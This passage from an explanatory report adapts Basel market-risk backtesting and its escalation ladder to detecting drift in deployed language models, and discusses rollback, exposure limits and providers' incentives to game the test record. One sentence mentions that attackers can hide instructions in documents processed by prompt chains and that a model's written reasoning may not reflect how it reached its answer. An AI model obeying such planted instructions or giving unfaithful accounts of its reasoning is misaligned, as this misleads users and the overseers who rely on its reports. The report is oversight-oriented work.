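| Richter and colleagues' test | Hundreds of prompts, up to 2,000 for small changes | At most a 5% chance, ever | Both versions, a scoring program | Hard, because a neural network places the bets |
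| Model equality testing | One sample of about 250 answers | A chosen rate for each test | Reference answers | Moderate |
| Log-probability tracking | About a day | Unknown in live use | An API that reports log probabilities | Easy to describe, but the result says nothing about harm |

For most evaluators with a stable baseline, the CUSUM chart is the best replacement for the exception count. It uses the same daily results, needs only addition and subtraction, and cuts the detection delay by about four fifths. A betting test takes more days, but its lifetime guarantee is worth the wait when a false alarm would do serious harm, such as by taking a widely used product out of service. With little extra work, an outsider can add an identity test to learn when something has changed and should be examined more closely.

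With any sequential method, the delay depends more on the number of answers than on the number of days. Distinguishing 3% from 2% with a 1% false alarm limit takes about 2,100 answers on average. At 500 a day that is more than four days, but an evaluator worried about a particular release could collect them all in its first afternoon. Those answers would all share that afternoon's server conditions, so the evaluator should run the validated version at the same time for comparison.

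## What should happen after an alarm?

Early detection helps only if somebody acts on the alarm. Bank supervisors agreed most of their response in advance, so a bank knows how much each further exception is likely to raise its capital requirement. A language model's provider could also plan its response in advance, but it has no capital requirement for a supervisor to raise, and its engineers may not know which part of the system to repair.

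### The Basel ladder

Under the 1996 rules, a bank's capital for market risk was roughly three times its ten-day VaR, and exceptions increased the multiplier. The current multiplier starts at 1.5 and applies to expected shortfall, but exceptions increase it by almost the same proportions.

| Exceptions in 250 days | 1996 multiplier | Current multiplier | Increase in capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 (green) | 3.00 | 1.50 | None |
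| 5 (amber) | 3.40 | 1.70 | 13% |
| 6 | 3.50 | 1.76 | 17% |
| 7 | 3.65 | 1.83 | 22% |
| 8 | 3.75 | 1.88 | 25% |
| 9 | 3.85 | 1.92 | 28% |
| 10 or more (red) | 4.00 | 2.00 | 33% |

The Basle Committee wanted each increase in the multiplier to bring the model back to about 99% coverage. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest coverage of 98%. If results are normally distributed, a 99% VaR is about 1.14 times a 98% VaR, so a multiplier of 3 should rise by about 0.4. For ten exceptions, the same calculation gives an increase of almost exactly 1. Very large losses are more common in real markets than under a normal distribution, so the increases may need to be larger.

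Under the 1996 text, the multiplier should rise for a bank in the amber zone unless the bank can demonstrate that its model is sound, for example with backtests of separate trading units or tests at other VaR levels. Putting the burden of proof on the bank is sensible because it knows its own positions and systems far better than the supervisor does. The current Basel Committee rules leave less room for argument. Under them, the supervisor is to impose an increase in the amber zone and use the count as a guide to its size.

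At ten exceptions the increase is automatic, and the bank must start improving its model immediately. The 1996 text allows one excuse, which the Basle Committee reserved for "the most extraordinary circumstances". If markets suddenly start behaving differently, all ten exceptions may have the same cause, and the supervisor may simply tell the bank to update its model quickly. Under the current rules, the supervisor can also disallow a model in the red zone.

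A trading desk with too many exceptions must move straight to the regulators' standard formula, with no gradual steps in between. It must use that formula until it has stayed within the limits for a year and has a green result on the profit-and-loss attribution test. If the desks that still qualify to use the bank's own models account for less than 10% of its market-risk capital, the whole bank loses the right to use them.

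### Sorting the exceptions

Banks must explain every exception, and the Basle Committee suggested four groups of explanations. Each has a rough counterpart for language models.

| Explanation | Bank example | Supervisor's response | Language-model counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty system | An overseas office reports its positions wrongly | Higher multiplier, and possibly loss of the model | Requests go to the wrong servers, or the judge stops working properly |
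| Imprecise model | VaR leaves out something that affects prices | Higher multiplier if the bank has this problem more than others | The evaluator measured the baseline on too few days |
| Bad luck or unusual markets | Volatility jumps | Often none | Chance, or harder requests in live traffic |
| Trading during the day | The bank takes on a large losing position after making its forecast | Possibly a higher multiplier | A customer adds a tool or changes a setting after validation |

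Bad luck is the most convenient explanation for an alarm. An evaluator can check that explanation by rerunning the test battery the same afternoon, but a bank can't repeat a trading day. It is therefore reasonable to demand more proof from a provider that blames chance than from a bank that does.

### A ladder for a language model

The ladder below is a proposal for the running example. It uses the CUSUM score, which rises when failures are more frequent than expected and raises an alarm at 11.1.

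| Zone | Trigger | Deadline | Who decides | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Score below 11.1 | Weekly review | The evaluator | Record and explain each exception |
| Amber | Score reaches 11.1 | Four extra runs the same day | A named product manager | Pause other updates, double the daily sample, and require human approval for actions that are hard to undo |
| Red | 56 or more failures in the 2,000 extra answers, or 125 or more in the next five days' 5,000 | Four hours | A named risk officer outside the product team | Restore the validated version, or withdraw the affected functions if that is impossible |
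| Red, severe | A person confirms one failure of a kind listed in advance, such as an unauthorised payment | Immediately | The officer on duty | Suspend the function wherever the provider offers it |

The amber restrictions end only if the five days of heavier sampling also look normal. As under the Basel presumption, the provider must produce evidence that the system is sound before the restrictions are lifted. If the failure rate has risen to 3%, the four extra runs will confirm the change 72% of the time, and the five-day check would catch it about 98% of the time.

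An unchanged system reaches amber about once in 500 days and then has less than a 2% chance of reaching red through these two checks. If all answers were independent, a false rollback would therefore happen about once in 80 years. In practice they are not independent, and on a day when server conditions alone raised the failure rate to 2.5%, the four extra runs would reach 56 failures about 21% of the time. Before anyone orders a rollback, the evaluator should run the same prompts through the validated version on the same servers.

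The deadlines are much shorter than a bank's because a language model's faults may last only days or weeks. Some actions need more evidence than others. Pausing updates causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, so a single alarm can justify it. Withdrawing a product that people rely on may do harm, so it requires either stronger evidence or a very serious failure.

Responsibility can remain vague unless the decision-makers are named. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, executives from the Bank of England and the international Financial Stability Board warn that having people check individual outputs is not enough. They want firms to assign responsibility for the whole process. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says that a person who challenges a model needs expertise, independence, and enough standing in the organisation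 to bring about change. A risk officer who needs the product team's consent for a rollback lacks both the independence and the standing.

A rollback also requires a working replacement. Breeden argues in *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* that firms should decide beforehand the limits at which they will disconnect an AI system, and that the replacement must be ready quickly enough for an emergency. If a call centre plans to replace its chatbot with people, they must already be trained and available, while a fallback model must already be running under the same monitoring. In the running example, this means testing the validated version with the daily battery too, even when nothing seems wrong.

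### What takes the place of capital

Extra capital helps a bank absorb its next loss and keep trading while it fixes its model, but it does not repair the model or prevent the loss. Most restrictions on an AI system reduce the number of people exposed to future failures, but do not compensate anyone for harm already done.

Exposure limits can still copy the logic of the Basel multiplier. Suppose an assistant handles 10,000 requests a day without human review and fails on 2%, or 200. If the failure rate rises to 3%, the provider could keep the expected number at 200 by letting the assistant handle only 6,667 requests alone and sending the rest to people or to the validated version. In general, the allowed volume is

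$$n_{\text{new}} = n_{\text{old}} \times \frac{f_{\text{old}}}{f_{\text{new}}},$$

where $f$ is the failure rate. The calculation assumes that the diverted requests don't fail. It also protects users only as a group, since each person whose request the assistant still handles alone faces the higher risk.

Releasing updates gradually limits how many requests a fault can affect before anyone detects it. Suppose an update raises the failure rate from 2% to 3% in a service with 100,000 requests a day. A full release would cause 1,000 extra failures a day, or about 5,000 in the five days that the CUSUM chart takes to raise an alarm. Releasing the update to 5% of traffic would reduce that to about 250 in the same period.

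Counting failures treats them as equally costly. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, instead weight each kind of response by its cost. If $p_i$ is the share of answers of kind $i$ and $C_i$ is what such an answer costs, the expected loss per answer is

$$L = \sum_i p_i C_i.$$

Suppose 1.9% of answers contain a minor error that costs €1, and 0.1% contain a serious one that costs €200. The expected loss is €0.22 per answer. If serious errors double to 0.2% while minor ones fall to 1.8%, the failure rate stays at 2%, but the expected loss rises to €0.42. A provider could use the expected loss to decide how much to hold in reserve or how much insurance to buy, which would be closer to what capital does for a bank.

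Some providers already compensate users informally. After the faults of spring 2026, Anthropic reset the usage limits of all Claude Code subscribers. That may be adequate when a coding assistant's memory fails. But compensation is a poor remedy when a wrong drug dose kills someone, so for such harms providers have to rely on limiting exposure.

### Can anyone repair the model?

The Basel ladder assumes that a bank can find and fix what is wrong. Michael Hsu, who until February 2025 was acting head of the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of US national banks, argues that this assumption fails for language models. His Risk.net article, *When AI models malfunction, address the problem not the math*, describes how risk managers can trace a VaR model's failed backtest to a component, such as an out-of-date price series, and repair that component. His *How Actionability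 Can Build Trust in Generative AI* compares such models to mechanical watches, which people can take apart. A language model has billions of interacting parameters, and nobody can yet trace a malfunction to the faulty part.

Hsu does not conclude that banks should avoid these models. He wants regulators to ask for "actionability" rather than interpretability, so that people can see enough of a system to correct it when it goes wrong, even if they don't understand the network inside. He suggests three ways to do this:

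- reading the model's written reasoning to find the faulty step;
- splitting a task into a chain of smaller prompts, each with an output that someone can check;
- recording what each AI agent did and which tools it used.

His main example is an investigation into money laundering. The bank's compliance staff write ten prompts instead of just asking whether a transaction is suspicious, including ones for summarising the transaction, marking each warning sign as true or false, and recommending whether to file a report. If the result is wrong, a reviewer can find the prompt that caused the error and rewrite it.

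A chain of prompts would also help to detect drift. Suppose a task has ten steps, each of which fails in 0.2% of cases, and any failed step spoils the result. The whole task then fails about 2% of the time. If an update raises one step's failure rate to 1.2%, the task's failure rate rises to about 3%. With 500 runs and the usual limit of 19 failures, an evaluator who checks only the final results has an 18% chance of an exception. An evaluator who checks every step, with a limit of six failures for each, has a 55% chance of catching the faulty step, with about the same false alarm rate. Checking every step would also show which one to investigate, but it would require judging ten times as many outputs.

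Hsu acknowledges that his remedies have limits. A model's written reasoning may not match how it reached its answer, and attackers can hide instructions in the documents that a chain of prompts processes. Long chains can become brittle, and records of agents' actions may be incomplete. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) disputes his choice of remedies, arguing that research into a model's inner workings can also lead to practical fixes.

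The objection is weaker for sudden drift. The six changes that Anthropic described were all outside the weights, in parts that engineers could inspect or reverse, much as a risk manager could with the parts of a VaR model. A provider can also restore an earlier version without understanding why the new one is worse.

The objection is much stronger when the change is in the weights. Restoring the old network also discards everything the new one did better, and engineers can't simply remove the part that causes the fault. The objection is strongest when the validated version already had the fault, because then there is no better version to restore.

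Even a problem that engineers could fix may have no clear owner. In an essay for the Systemic Risk Centre (2025), Hsu points out that banks manage models, software and purchased services under separate rules, often in separate departments. ChatGPT resembles all three. An alarm about a purchased chatbot could therefore pass between the model-risk, software and supplier teams while the fault continues. The named decision-maker needs authority over all three teams.

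### Incentives to keep the record clean

The Basle Committee meant the rising multiplier to reward accurate models, and it mostly does. Suppose two banks hold the same portfolio, with normally distributed results. The first reports an accurate VaR, and the second reports a VaR 19% too low, which gives 97% coverage. If the supervisor applied the scale of multipliers mechanically, exceptions would raise the second bank's multiplier by an average of 21%, compared with 2% for the first. The second bank would still need about 4% less capital, because its VaR is lower. If it understated VaR by 29%, it would need about 9% less, because the multiplier can rise by at most a third. The supervisor's power to disallow the model therefore has to supply the remaining deterrent.

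A bank that overstates its VaR must hold more capital. Many banks overstated it anyway in calm markets, so capital was evidently not their only concern. The provider of a language model, by contrast, is tempted to overstate its baseline failure rate, because a higher baseline loosens its limit without penalty. Publishing the baseline would discourage this, because a provider that claimed a failure rate of 3% instead of 2% would look worse to its customers. The evaluator should also measure the baseline again after a long record without exceptions.

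Selective reruns are harder to notice. If the failure rate doubles to 4%, a single daily run has a 62% chance of producing an exception. If the provider runs the battery three times a day and reports only the best result, the chance that it reports an exception falls to 24%. For a rise to 3%, the chance falls from 18% to less than 1%. The evaluator should fix the time and number of runs in advance and log every run. A missing result should count as an exception, as it does for banks. Otherwise, a provider could hide a bad result by claiming that the test had crashed.

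A provider could also escape a bad record by releasing a new version and restarting the count. A bank must wait a year before a failed desk can use its model again, which is too long for software that changes every few weeks. The evaluator could instead require 20 runs of the battery, spread over several days, with fewer than 250 failures in total. A system that still failed 3% of the time would have less than a 1% chance of passing.

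Basel lets a bank disregard an exception caused by a risk that its model can't represent, but only if the bank holds a separate capital charge for that risk larger than the entire loss. If a desk loses €1.5 million against a VaR of €1 million, a separate charge of €0.8 million is not enough, even though it exceeds the €0.5 million of loss above VaR. Some providers will similarly argue that a failure doesn't matter because another safeguard catches it. By the same standard, they should have to show that the safeguard stops the whole failure, not just that it makes the failure less common.

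The most serious conflict of interest is that most providers evaluate their own models. The Federal Reserve's guidance warns about conflicts between the people who develop a model and those who validate it, even within one bank. A practical compromise is for an outside evaluator to keep the prompts, run the battery and choose the judge, while the provider supplies the change log and access to the validated version. This would stop the provider from choosing which results count, though the evaluator would still need the provider's help to diagnose many faults.

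### What regulators and developers require now

US bank regulators replaced their main guidance on model risk in April 2026. The new guidance covers backtesting and ongoing checks, and suggests that banks consider adjusting, recalibrating or rebuilding a model whose performance departs from expectations. But it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and says banks should use their general risk-management practices to guide the controls on such systems. The guidance is unenforceable even for the models it covers, although supervisors can act against unsafe practices. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin issued the same day, adds that the agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI.

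In November 2026 the OCC (2026) partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", following a recent executive order, and bases the strength of controls on the consequences of failure rather than on technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need stricter control than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafting. According to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may set thresholds and routes for escalation based on the possible consequences. For important uses, they may also document and test how they would suspend the system and recover. These points resemble the ladder above, but the framework creates no enforceable requirements.

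*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks and that their umbrella group has published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners to use. Outside banking, the EU's AI Act sets legal requirements, while the main US framework for managing AI risk is voluntary.

No regulator or developer appears to run a Basel-style count of exceptions on a deployed language model. Basel's zones have been adapted for other models, though. *Multivariate Residual Estimation Risk* (2026) applies them to a quarterly test in which even an acceptable model breaches its limit almost half the time, so the amber zone runs from 13 to 17 breaches over 20 quarters. The same calculation would work for a language model, but somebody would still have to decide what should happen in each zone.

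After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic committed mainly to preventing more of them. It promised to run a broad set of evaluations on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to test the effect of each line. Changes that might make the model less capable will go through a waiting period and a gradual release, and more of Anthropic's staff will use the same version as the public. Anthropic also reran its automated code review on the changes that had caused the lost reasoning. Claude Opus 4.7 found the error when it had access to all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 did not. These precautions are sensible, but none commits the company to restoring an earlier version after a set number of failures or by a set deadline.
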